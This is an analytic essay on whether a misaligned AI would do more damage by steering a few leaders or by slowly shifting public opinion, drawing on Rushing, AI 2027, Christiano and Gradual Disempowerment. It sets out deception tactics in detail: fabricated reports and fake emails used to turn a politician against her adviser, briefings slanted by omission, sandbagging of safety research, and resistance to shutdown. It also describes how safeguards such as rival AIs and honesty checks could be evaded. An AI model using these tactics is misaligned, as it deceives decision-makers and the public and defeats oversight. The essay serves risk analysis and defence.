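# Concentrated and diffuse influence by a misaligned AI: which would be noticed, and which would fail

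## Two ways an AI could gain influence over people

An AI system influences people when its output changes what they believe, feel or do. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on trials at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) asks whether the person would have taken that action, held that belief or had that feeling without the system. Most such influence is ordinary and welcome. For example, when a user asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule, the answer changes what the user believes, as the user wanted.

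A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some biased systems do not meet this definition. If a company orders its chatbot to praise the company's products, the chatbot is doing what its developer intended, and the fault lies with the company. If a chatbot leans to one side because its training text did, nobody intended the bias, but the chatbot is not pursuing an aim. A model does meet the definition if a foreign state uses its training data to make it loyal to that state, because the developer would reject that loyalty.

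A misaligned AI could try to gain influence over people in two ways. *Concentrated influence* means swaying a small number of people who make important decisions. Suppose a minister has to decide how strictly to regulate AI developers, and an AI assistant prepares her daily briefing from departmental papers. Every sentence in the briefing is true, but the costs of strict rules appear on the first page, while the accidents that prompted the rules appear near the end or are left out. After a few months, she chooses the weaker version of the bill and regards the choice as her own. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests, more as a hunch than a finding, that much AI persuasion would work this way, by heavily emphasizing some evidence and omitting the rest.

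*Diffuse influence* means slightly shifting the beliefs or choices of very many people. Suppose a public chatbot answers a million questions about the same bill, and each answer favors the weak version slightly more than the evidence warrants. Almost every reader keeps the opinion they had before, but if one in a thousand changes their mind, the chatbot has changed a thousand people's opinions.

### How widely people use these systems

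AI systems already have the access that both examples assume. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and over 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Its main rivals are similarly large. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, gives about a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini and over a billion for Meta AI, but warns that monthly and weekly counts are not comparable.

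OpenAI now sells personal agents called dots, which run all the time and act without a prompt. According to Mediasat, they look through a user's connected email and calendar and flag changes the user may have missed. An agent like this can answer questions as a chatbot does, but it also chooses what to bring to the user's attention.

In government, the best-documented case is the Pentagon. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. By the end of August 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, counted over 1.7 million unique users among more than 3 million personnel. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's estimate that about half a million of them use generative AI almost every day. The same official said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used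 such tools when the second Trump administration began, and that the most capable models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count, which is hard to reconcile with the running total of 1.7 million in the department's own release.

Not all of this work is clerical. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) lists planning and policy among the tasks that the military version of ChatGPT supports, and quotes the department's head, Pete Hegseth, telling staff that AI "should be your teammate". Pentagon officials also use AI to produce reports for Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). A slant in such a report could reach legislators who have never used the AI.

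Other governments are more cautious. Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to generate replies to members of parliament or the press with AI, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). All of these figures measure access, which is only the first condition for influence. A chatbot has little opportunity to change someone's politics when they ask it to repair a spreadsheet formula.

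### What kind of evidence exists

Researchers are studying the hypothesis that a deployed model would deliberately seek influence over people for months or years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers such scenarios in its risk reports. Writers who think this is likely tend to state their assumptions openly. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* assumes, for simplicity, that the AIs are trying hard to convince people of specific false things. It describes two ways this could happen. A hostile actor could tamper with a model's training to instil a secret loyalty, or powerful AI systems could turn out to seek power in general.

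Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, from cases of human influence and from accidents. Gausen reports on nearly 100,000 participants in randomised trials, which assign each person a version of a system by chance. About 77,000 took part in a study of persuasion, which found that larger models are more persuasive and that extra training can make small, open models as persuasive as the largest ones. Another 16,000 played games of deception with AI systems, and 3,500 talked for a month with models that the researchers had adjusted to seek a closer or more distant relationship with the user.

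Trials like these show what a system can do to people under conditions that researchers arrange, but not what a deployed system would try to do unasked. Human cases, such as an adviser who secretly works for another government, fill part of this gap because the intent and the concealment were real. But unlike an AI, a human adviser can go to prison and cannot hold a million conversations at once. Accidents, where a developer releases a model with a tendency it did not want, show how quickly users and developers notice a change that nobody was trying to hide. They are weaker evidence of how quickly people would notice a change that a system was trying to hide. According to the *gradual disempowerment* argument, people could lose control in small steps as AI systems take over work that once needed them, even without a deliberate plan.

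### The common argument

People who compare the two routes often reason along the following lines.

1. Leaders offer high *leverage*, which is how much the outcome changes for each person the AI sways. One minister can settle a bill that a million voters can only grumble about.
2. Leaders live under heavy *scrutiny*, which is how closely others watch a person's decisions and sources of advice. Rivals, journalists, civil servants and auditors all have reasons to ask why a minister changed course.
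3. Exposure brings backlash. Once people learn that an AI has been steering a leader, they remove the AI and distrust whatever it touched.
4. Small shifts across a population are weak. Most people's opinions on most questions never decide anything.
5. Such shifts are also hard to see and hard to undo. Opinion drifts for many reasons, and no single conversation looks wrong.

The conclusion is that concentrated influence is powerful but fragile, while diffuse influence is weak but durable.

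Each premise has some support. The third fits recent events especially well, since leaders have run into trouble merely for using a chatbot. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes the outcry after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, posted that he had checked a disputed point with Gemini. In October 2026, American lawmakers questioned President Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that someone could manipulate its answers, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

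These cases support the second premise less than they seem to. *Detection* here means establishing that steering is taking place. The public learned that leaders in Seoul and Washington had reportedly consulted a chatbot, in Lee's case because he announced it himself. Finding out whether the answers were slanted would have required a separate inquiry.

### Four quantities that the argument runs together

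The labels "powerful but fragile" and "weak but durable" each combine several claims that could be true or false independently. The table lists what the common argument assumes about each.

| Quantity | What it measures | Minister's assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Change in the outcome for each person the AI sways | High | Low |
| Chance of detection | How likely someone is to establish that steering is taking place | High | Low |
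| Cost of being caught | What the AI stands to lose after detection | High | Seldom stated |
| Ease of reversal | How readily people can stop the influence and undo its effects | High | Low |

Leverage is measured per person, so it does not show how much a route achieves in total. One in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users is 1.2 million people. Whether influencing that many people matters depends on how close the decision is and whether they have any say in it.

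The argument also tends to omit *attribution*, which means tracing a detected shift in opinion or decisions to a particular AI system. A pollster might find that support for a bill has fallen faster than events explain and still not know whether a chatbot, a television series or the price of petrol was responsible. In the minister's case there are fewer possible causes, and the briefings may be on file.

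*Reversal* requires both stopping the source of influence and undoing its effects. The department can switch off the minister's assistant in an afternoon, but undoing its effects may be very hard if the bill has become law or companies have planned around it. The developer can retrain the public chatbot, but the people who changed their minds will not know which opinions to revisit.

A little arithmetic shows why it matters to keep these apart. Let *N* be the number of people the AI reaches and *L* the leverage on each, so that the total effect is *N* × *L*. Let *p* be the chance of detection and *r* the share of the effect that people manage to reverse once they have detected it. If nobody reverses anything without first detecting it, the effect that remains on average is

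*N* × *L* × (1 − *p* × *r*).

In a hypothetical example, if people detect a campaign 90% of the time but can then reverse only 10% of its effect, 91% of the effect survives on average. If they detect another campaign only 30% of the time but can then reverse 90% of its effect, a smaller share survives, 73%. A route can therefore be easy to notice and still do lasting damage, so calling it "fragile" can be misleading.

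The formula omits the consequences a system would face if caught because they affect whether it would try, but don't repair the damage if it does. The threat of retraining or withdrawal can deter only a system that foresees it and cares about what happens afterward. Much therefore depends on the system's *time horizon*, which is how far into the future it cares about outcomes and can plan for them. (AI evaluations use the same phrase differently, for the length of task a model can complete.) *Replacement risk*, the chance that a developer retires, retrains or replaces a model before its plan succeeds, applies to every slow plan, including one that nobody has noticed.

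### Few people and closely watched people

Small groups of people who are almost unknown to the public often help shape major decisions. The common argument depends on the assumption that if only a few people are involved, they will be closely watched. That assumption is easy to miss because it is true of some people, such as ministers.

In Britain, for example, a freedom-of-information request established that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025 (Tech.eu, *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business*, 2026). A government spokesperson added that officials use a range of AI tools to support the work the two ministers direct. One such tool, Consult, sped up the analysis of over 50,000 public responses to a review of the water sector. Scrutiny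 of the ministers worked as the second premise implies it should, since a member of the public could ask what a minister does with a chatbot and get an answer. It is much less clear who would notice if a summary of 50,000 responses gave one group of complaints too little space.

Scrutiny does sometimes extend to staff. In November 2026 a newspaper published photographs that led Downing Street to confirm that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before the prime minister spoke in Cardiff. Downing Street said nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026). But an options paper on procurement usually doesn't attract cameras the way a prime minister's speech does.

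High stakes do not guarantee close oversight either. The Pentagon unit that oversees responsible AI use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, two months after GenAI.mil opened. UA.News' *GAO* attributes this finding to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department's Responsible AI Working Council also held no meetings from the end of 2024 until August 2025. Pentagon planners also answer to superiors and inspectors, so the empty posts do not mean that nobody was overseeing their use of AI, but few people had that specific job while AI use was growing fastest.

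A system that talks to a whole population can also be watched closely. Anyone with an account can ask a public chatbot the same question a hundred times and compare the answers. Developers can study its conversation logs, and outside experts can probe it for unwanted behaviour. Gausen lists both among the ways to evaluate AI influence. Few outsiders can do any of this with an assistant that uses confidential papers to serve one minister's office.

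## The view that a few decision-makers are the main danger

Some writers on AI risk believe that concentrated influence, which the common argument calls fragile, may be more dangerous than diffuse influence if few outsiders can check the assistant in a minister's office. They expect leaders to rely heavily on AI advice once it is better than human advice, and they doubt that anyone would notice if a small part of it were false.

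The fullest case for this view is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, which Cody Rushing posted in early 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Rushing had been running tabletop exercises, role-playing games about a period of very fast AI progress. Players have to decide how persuasive the AI systems are once the systems do every remote job better than people and have made AI research a hundred times faster. Rushing thinks most players underestimate how persuasive such systems would be.

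Rushing believes that a system like this could get most people to do something slightly outside what they would normally consider, such as turning against a trusted colleague, but does not claim that it could convince them that one plus one is three. Rushing also doubts that it would need to. The essay assumes, pessimistically, that developers find it hard to train models to do what they want, that different models help one another deceive people, and that nobody has put safeguards in place.

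### How an AI would earn a leader's trust

Many people imagine AI persuasion as a kind of sales pitch. Rushing thinks this is the wrong picture. A customer knows that the salesman wants something, but a leader with a very capable AI adviser would have good reasons to trust it. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI gives good advice for a long time. The leader follows it, does well and learns to rely on it.
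2. To save time, the leader lets the AI decide which documents and messages deserve attention, and reads its summaries of the rest.
3. The AI makes a false claim. It arrives in the same helpful tone as the true ones, some of which were surprising too.
4. A leader who distrusts the AI has to check its work, and falls behind rivals who don't bother.

The third step works best if the AI rarely lies. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims in a year and one is false. If the leader's staff check one claim in twenty, picked at random, there is a 95% chance that they will miss the false one, find nothing wrong, and trust the AI more than before. Rushing points to the same imbalance, in which the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, on particular decisions, while people may have to stay vigilant all the time.

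Rushing also lists what generally leads people to believe a claim. They are more likely to believe it if the source has a good track record, if colleagues and authorities believe it, if they hear it often, if it would bring them money or power, if it suits what they already think, or if the evidence looks good. An AI adviser could use nearly all of these. For example, it could tell a politician that almost any proposal will help her constituents and therefore her re-election.

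Rushing considers a person's determination to find out what is true the hardest factor to exploit. Rushing expects that most government officials will not make that effort, though members of the public might. If that is right, a busy leader could be easier to mislead than an ordinary voter, even though more people are watching the leader.

The fourth step is less convincing for politicians than for companies. *Rushing* compares distrustful leaders to firms that slow their employees down with constraints. But politicians compete for votes as well as on speed, and some voters may prefer a leader who keeps AI at a distance. A leader could also check only major decisions carefully, which would add little delay. However, this would fail if the decision that mattered to the AI did not look major.

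### The case of the disloyal adviser

Rushing's essay opens with the example of an AI whose goal is to make a busy politician falsely believe that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her.

The AI once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the politician dismissed them. As a result, her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs and her approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping her recover, and she concluded that she should listen when it disagrees with her.

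Over a month, the AI tells her about the adviser directly, and other evidence seems to confirm what it says. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think-tank report, which the AI fabricated, contains graphs showing that his foreign policy advice has consistently been wrong. She gets angry emails from constituents, some real and some fake, about the very issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find.

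She does not give in easily. She thinks it over alone, remembers times when the AI was wrong, and ends up very uncertain. But the decision is hard, and on hard decisions she relies on the adviser that has proved most capable, which is the AI.

No message in this story has to be brilliant. The accusation is believable because advisers do sometimes betray the people they work for, and because the AI has told the politician surprising things before that turned out to be true. She even asks for the other side of the argument, as a careful person should, but this check fails because she asks the AI to provide it. Rushing expects most real cases to be less dramatic, since a leader would have no special reason to question one claim among hundreds.

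The false report is the riskiest part of the AI's plan, because an outsider could check it. A commenter on the essay gave a British example. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing an earlier visit to the UK by the Israeli team. An AI had made up the visit, and the local police chief resigned over the affair. Nobody seems to have intended this, but an AI's false claim still passed through an organization and into a real decision. Such a claim can come to light because anyone can look up whether a football team visited a country, whereas it is much harder to check whether a briefing gave an adviser's successes enough space.

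The adviser could also defend himself, but Rushing doubts that this would help much. If the AI filters the politician's messages, she may never see his defense, or she may see an unfair summary of it. If he goes to her office, she hears one argument against the many she has already accepted. As a historical example, Rushing points to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. The comparison is imperfect because the executives were paid to hold that belief, whereas the politician gains nothing from losing a loyal adviser. It fits better when the false belief is convenient for her, for example if the adviser had been urging her to do something unpopular.

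### Reaching a leader through other people

Much of the evidence in Rushing's example reaches the politician through other people, which weakens the common assumption that leaders are hard to steer because rivals, journalists and civil servants watch them closely. If a journalist asked whether she had let a chatbot decide her adviser's future, she could honestly answer that her chief of staff, a think tank and her own constituents had all raised concerns. A rule forbidding her to use AI would have stopped the direct warning, but not the report or the emails.

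Rushing describes the lie as arriving with support from six other sources that all trace back to the same AI. Suppose the politician initially thinks there is a 1% chance that her adviser is disloyal. Five sources then accuse him, and each would be four times as likely to accuse a disloyal adviser as a loyal one. If the five formed their views independently, the odds that he is disloyal rise by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, and she should now be about 91% sure that he is. If all five are repeating one source, the odds rise only by a factor of four, and she should be about 4% sure. A politician who does not know that her sources share an origin will treat them as independent and become far too sure that her adviser is disloyal.

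This argument is strongest for the little-known officials who prepare the papers behind major decisions, such as the Pentagon staff who use AI to write reports for Congress. A government normally catches some mistakes because several departments review the same proposal. A transport official may exaggerate the benefits of a new railway, and a finance official will point this out. If both use the same model to prepare their papers, and the model favors the railway, their agreement is much weaker evidence for the project than it appears.

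The copies of the model would not need to communicate for this to happen. They have the same training, so they may lean the same way on a given question. A more elaborate plan, like the one against the adviser, would require them to keep their stories consistent. Rushing notes that an AI has a harder time persuading many people if its copies do not share a memory, though copies with access to the same documents could still coordinate.

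To show that governments are adopting AI quickly, Rushing cites Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The US government has also created a Tech Force of about 1,000 specialists to speed up adoption across its agencies. In Canada, Rob Ashton, a candidate for the leadership of the New Democratic Party, was campaigning against job losses to AI when someone noticed that ChatGPT had written answers to questions on Reddit in his name. Rushing allows that Ashton's staff may have been responsible. If so, the case is a small example of AI reaching the public through a politician who is wary of it. None of these examples involves an AI with aims of its own.

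Working through a leader's surroundings also makes the AI more likely to be noticed, because every additional person it has to mislead might compare notes with a colleague or ring the think tank to ask about its data. Once the plan includes thousands of letters from constituents, it starts to resemble an attempt to sway the public and would leave similar traces.

### The comparison with human advisers

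One commenter on the essay doubted that AI advisers would be a new kind of problem. The commenter argued that human technical advisers are often biased too. They exaggerate the threats their own field studies, and some have political leanings. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. This causes trouble but has not destroyed democracies, and the commenter expected roughly the same from AI. The commenter had low confidence in this and made an exception for systems superhuman at persuasion or decision-making.

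The commenter also expected developers to control what their models tell people about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The commenter then asked what catastrophic idea an AI would convince leaders of that human advisers never would have.

Rushing replied that human advisers have done limited damage for two reasons. One adviser has had difficulty influencing many decision-makers at once, and leaders have done nearly all the important thinking themselves. They have judged whether a claim was true, asked what the adviser stood to gain and listened to people who disagreed. A strong AI could remove both protections. It would be an executive assistant as well as an adviser, so it would often stand between the leader and the documents and conversations she needs to judge its advice.

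Asked for a concrete catastrophe, Rushing had no particular guess, but suggested that an AI could influence many decisions that are harmless individually and catastrophic together. Distrusting one good adviser might be one of them. This makes the danger more plausible, because no single decision has to be extraordinary. It also makes the plan longer, which gives people more opportunities to notice a pattern. Rushing agreed that developers would try to control what their models say on the biggest questions, but had no strong view on whether they would succeed.

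The two sides differ mainly over how far leaders will have to defer to the AI. The commenter assumed that leaders could still follow an argument, at least with the help of advisers who disagree with one another, so a biased adviser would be one voice among several. Rushing assumed that leaders would have handed over much of their reading and thinking to the AI because it does both better. After the two sides compared assumptions, the commenter agreed that with systems as capable as Rushing's, the temptation to defer on every question of strategy would probably be strong. The commenter had already allowed for this by making an exception for a world in which leaders can no longer understand events, even with advisers arguing both sides, and in which doing nothing would be disastrous.

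They still disagreed about what to call the problem. The commenter found it odd to call it persuasion when the argument hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is, and preferred to call it a temptation to defer. The choice of term matters because trials like those at the AI Security Institute measure how far a conversation with a model changes someone's mind, and a model could do no better than average in such a trial and still steer a leader who has stopped reading the original documents.

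Neither side spent long on another human comparison, the adviser who secretly works for someone else, which is closer to what Rushing has in mind. A scientist who worries too much about her own field usually does so openly, and her colleagues learn to make allowances. People can't do this with an adviser whose loyalty they don't know about.

### Leaders in *AI 2027*

The exercises Rushing ran are based on *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. It is a forecast written as fiction, so its events are not evidence that anything similar will happen. But it describes in detail how leaders might come to depend on an AI they have reason to distrust.

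By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. The company's staff can barely follow its work. They oversee it much as a board of directors oversees a company, hearing reports and approving plans without seeing most of what happens. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. It is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could not always distinguish honest statements from those that only looked honest.

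In the AI 2027 scenario, the company OpenBrain catches Agent-4 after an older model, Agent-3, discovers that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to their workings, which suggests they had been doing it badly on purpose. Other tests show that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. The safety team asks the company to stop using it. Then someone leaks the team's memo to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

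The government and the company set up a joint committee to decide what to do. Worried researchers warn that the project depends on Agent-4 and that continuing to trust it could lead to an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive, who pretends to be neutral, proposes a compromise with more safety training and better monitoring. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the risk. Agent-4 becomes more cautious and continues designing a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims.

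In this version, scrutiny works as the common argument predicts. People detect the problem and the backlash is severe. The AI stays in use anyway, because the leaders depend on it and fear losing a race. Agent-4 does not have to argue its own case to the committee, because human executives who have their own reasons to continue argue it instead. The vote also shows how much influence a few people can have in a small group, since two members could have reversed the result by changing their minds.

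The scenario's writers chose that result, and in their other ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. They say in a note that they find it very plausible that nobody would have caught an AI like this. AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, suggests that a system as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 might resist being shut down.

### Safeguards and their weak points

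Rushing proposes several safeguards but doubts that any clearly solves the problem. The most promising may be to have rival AIs check one another. If a leader has two AI advisers she trusts equally, one could expose the other's false claims.

This works only if the second AI's goals lead it to expose the first. Rushing suggests that even AIs with different goals might cooperate in deceiving people. The second AI must also be able to notice the deception, so someone must have set up a system that lets it examine the first one's work.

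Even then, the leader has to decide what to do when her advisers disagree. Rushing imagines several reactions. The leader might conclude that AIs often disagree and adopt a procedure for reaching an answer anyway, lose trust in both, or start to favor one. She might realize that one was wrong and trust it less, or dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake that AIs sometimes make. Only some of these reactions would protect her. One field of research on this problem is AI debate, in which two systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. Rushing hopes it will produce good procedures but does not consider it foolproof.

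If a government uses one model everywhere, Rushing recommends making it hard for the copies to coordinate, for example by avoiding large shared memory stores. Governments may find this inconvenient, because an assistant is more useful when it remembers what other departments are doing. But officials can follow the advice without knowing whether their model is misaligned.

Other proposals depend on someone noticing a lie. Outside researchers could test whether models tell the truth and publicize the results widely enough to reach the government. An official who spots a false claim could report it to the developer, which could then retrain the model while it is in use. Rushing suggests that retraining the model may be easier than changing the minds of everyone who already believes the claim. Better tools for recognizing AI-written text would help politicians judge their mail. Rushing thinks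 these tools are working better than ever but may not keep up.

Developers could also try to train models to care about the truth. Rushing is skeptical of this, because a model that is trying to deceive people has presumably already been through safety training that failed. Developers could also offer the model something in return for reporting its own lies, or use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to detect when it is lying. They might also borrow from AI control, a field that looks for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be misaligned, for instance by retraining it on the failures they catch.

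Many of these measures are designed to catch lies, but a briefing that leaves out relevant facts could still pass a test for honesty if every sentence in it is true. A rival AI would need to read the original papers to find the omissions. If it saw only the finished briefing, it would be no more likely than the minister to notice them.

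## The view that slow steering of a whole population is the main danger

Some writers think the greater danger is an AI that slowly influences a whole population, for example through the chatbots voters use. Protecting a minister's office from a deceptive adviser would do nothing to prevent this. If an AI captures one leader, voters can remove her, and journalists and judges can carry on as before. But if the voters, journalists and judges have all shifted slightly, they will choose and judge the next leader with the same slant. Leaders also absorb the culture around them, so a shift in the culture eventually reaches them too.

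### Failure without a moment of alarm

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubted the familiar picture of a hostile machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His own account starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A system can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the answer. Machine learning therefore tends to improve persuasion faster than it improves honest advice.

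Christiano expects institutions to pursue more and more of these measurable substitutes. For example, a police force told to reduce complaints might eventually suppress them. People would notice and fix the early failures, but as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to fix them too. Many would sense that something was wrong, while others would correctly point out that people were getting richer. Most people might never agree that society had gone off course.

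The second half of *What failure looks like* adds AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so training may not remove it. Early on, it would try to look harmless and useful, perhaps by making sensible policy recommendations so that more people consulted it. This scenario ends suddenly, once society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Gradual influence helps make a takeover possible in this case, so the two routes are less separate than the common argument suggests.

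In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes looks more closely at how an AI might influence ordinary people and finds little evidence that short messages change minds. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, and political canvassing seems to have small effects at best. But friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do, and no campaign has been able to give every voter a close friend. An AI companion could talk to someone for as long as they liked. An AI assistant could gain similar trust as Rushing's AI adviser does, by being right whenever the user can check.

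Barnes gave a 30% chance that developers could build such a companion at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes gave the same chance for the assistant, but called the numbers "very made-up". Barnes made these estimates when GPT-3 was a current model, and expected the technology to take several years to spread. Chatbots have since spread widely, but regular use does not show that people let chatbots decide what they believe.

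In Barnes's worst case, persuasive AI helps ideologies keep their followers. Today, children often drift away from their parents' beliefs and converts lose interest. If AI prevented these losses, the ideologies that spread most aggressively would do best, and their followers might avoid outside sources for fear of manipulation. Society could split into groups that cannot cooperate. Barnes still considered this problem perhaps a tenth as large as more standard failures of AI alignment.

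Damage to shared reasoning could matter well before an AI takes control of anything. People who reason a little worse together are slower to recognize and solve any problem, including a misaligned AI. Their last chance to prevent a takeover may come years before it happens, and poor public judgment would make that last chance come sooner. This is speculative, because defenses against persuasion may improve too. Radio helped dictators spread propaganda, for example, but more stations also gave listeners more points of view.

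### How society could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people could lose control slowly. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that none of these systems can run without people. If AI does most of the work and thinking, people lose the protection of being needed, and their votes and purchases also count for less.

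In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI may eventually do those too. A company that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to one that didn't. People might live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and many people could not afford necessities.

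Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. AI could also find ideas that exploit human weaknesses faster than people learn to resist those ideas.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with "rentier states", which get their money from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to citizens. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and equipped with automated police might need its citizens even less. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws that few legislators understood.

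Kulveit and colleagues worry that these three systems would make one another worse rather than correct one another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. Citizens can pay their bills again, but they now rely on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the public comes to admire AI, politicians will find it easier to hand over more decisions to it.

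Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as "effectively irreversible" because people would lose their means of changing course. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers, and protesters have little power over a state that can predict and stop protests. A country that refused to automate might fall behind those that did. But these problems belong to a late stage, and they think people can still intervene now, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or measuring how much popular content humans still create.

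### Drift and deliberate steering

Companies, governments and individuals could bring all this about by following ordinary incentives, even if no AI planned or sought power and every AI did what its owner asked. An AI that shifted public opinion on purpose would be a different threat, closer to the influence-seeking systems that Christiano describes. Only some of the arguments about drift apply to it.

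| Argument about drift | Does it apply to a deliberate influencer? |
|---|---|
| People get more of their news, advice and company from AI | Yes, because one slant could reach all of them |
| Companies and governments benefit from relying on AI | Partly, because they would hesitate to remove it but might not share its aim |
| Power in one area brings power in others | Yes, if the change in opinion affects laws or spending |
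| No single system is responsible | No, because developers could retrain the system if they identified it |
| People lose the means to change course | Not at first, because they still have wages and votes |

Ordinary incentives can help or hinder a deliberate influencer, depending on what it wants. If it wants weaker safety rules, some AI companies may lobby for the same thing, but they will lobby against anything that would cost them money.

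The last row weakens the claim that diffuse influence is hard to undo. A million people who think slightly worse of a bill still have their jobs and their right to vote, so they could change their minds. Anyone who expects a deliberate shift to last needs a reason that applies while people are still economically and politically necessary.

### Why a shift might outlast its source

People may repeat a chatbot's view as their own. Suppose a chatbot changes 1,000 people's minds, and each person who changes their mind persuades an average of half a person more. The total is 1,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 2,000 people. If the developer corrects the chatbot after the first 1,000, the other 1,000 still change their minds. But if each person persuades only a tenth of a person, the total is about 1,111, so only about 111 more people change their minds after the correction. The size of the effect depends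 on how many others each person persuades, which is hard to measure. Barnes believes that friends and partners can be very influential, but also that people currently pass ideas on with fairly low accuracy. This makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that a slight slant would survive being retold.

Institutions may also adapt to the new opinion. A small shift could decide a close vote on a bill, and once companies and officials have planned around the new law, it is hard to repeal even if the public changes its mind. There is historical evidence that institutions adapt to lasting pressures. Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking public education and political rights to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers, but those pressures were much larger than a slight change in opinion. The tobacco campaign is a closer comparison because it influenced both attitudes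 and policy. Many governments later restricted smoking, so such effects can last for decades without being permanent.

Finally, later AI systems may learn the slant from text that earlier systems helped produce. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could get Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, to behave like Sydney.

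This is the only one of the three mechanisms for which they offer an example from AI, and the example has limits. A model may be able to imitate Sydney for the same reason it can imitate Hamlet, and act like neither unless prompted. Commercial developers also usually adjust their public models to prevent Sydney-like behavior, which they can do because they know what to look for. A faint political slant spread across millions of ordinary documents would be harder to find and remove, but it might also disappear among the other opinions in the training data.

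### Whether a small advantage would be enough

The LessWrong essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to take over a country. A friend of the writer thought that society would adapt to any new way of gaining power. The writer replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had all gained enormous power by human means. An AI could support many ambitious people, give more help to those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis. The writer also cites users who have damaged their own lives under a chatbot's influence as evidence that existing systems can strongly sway some people.

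History shows that such takeovers are possible, but not that anyone can reliably arrange them. The writer accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, and suggests that an AI could improve its odds by supporting many of them. But each additional person adds a risk of exposure. Suppose an AI supports 100 people, each with an independent 1% chance of success and 5% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, but the chance that at least one exposes the plan is over 99%. The plan's success then depends on whether people recognize the first exposure as part of a larger plan.

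The essay supports the diffuse view only in part, because it describes the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets. Winning over one of them could give an AI access to almost a billion users, and influencing that one person would then be a way to influence the population.

Commenters raised several doubts:

- One suspected that evolution had already made people very good at persuasion, so AI would surpass them at mathematics much earlier. The same commenter was less sure after considering how well language models do in written debates, but another replied that people who join a debate forum may be unusually open to reasoned argument.
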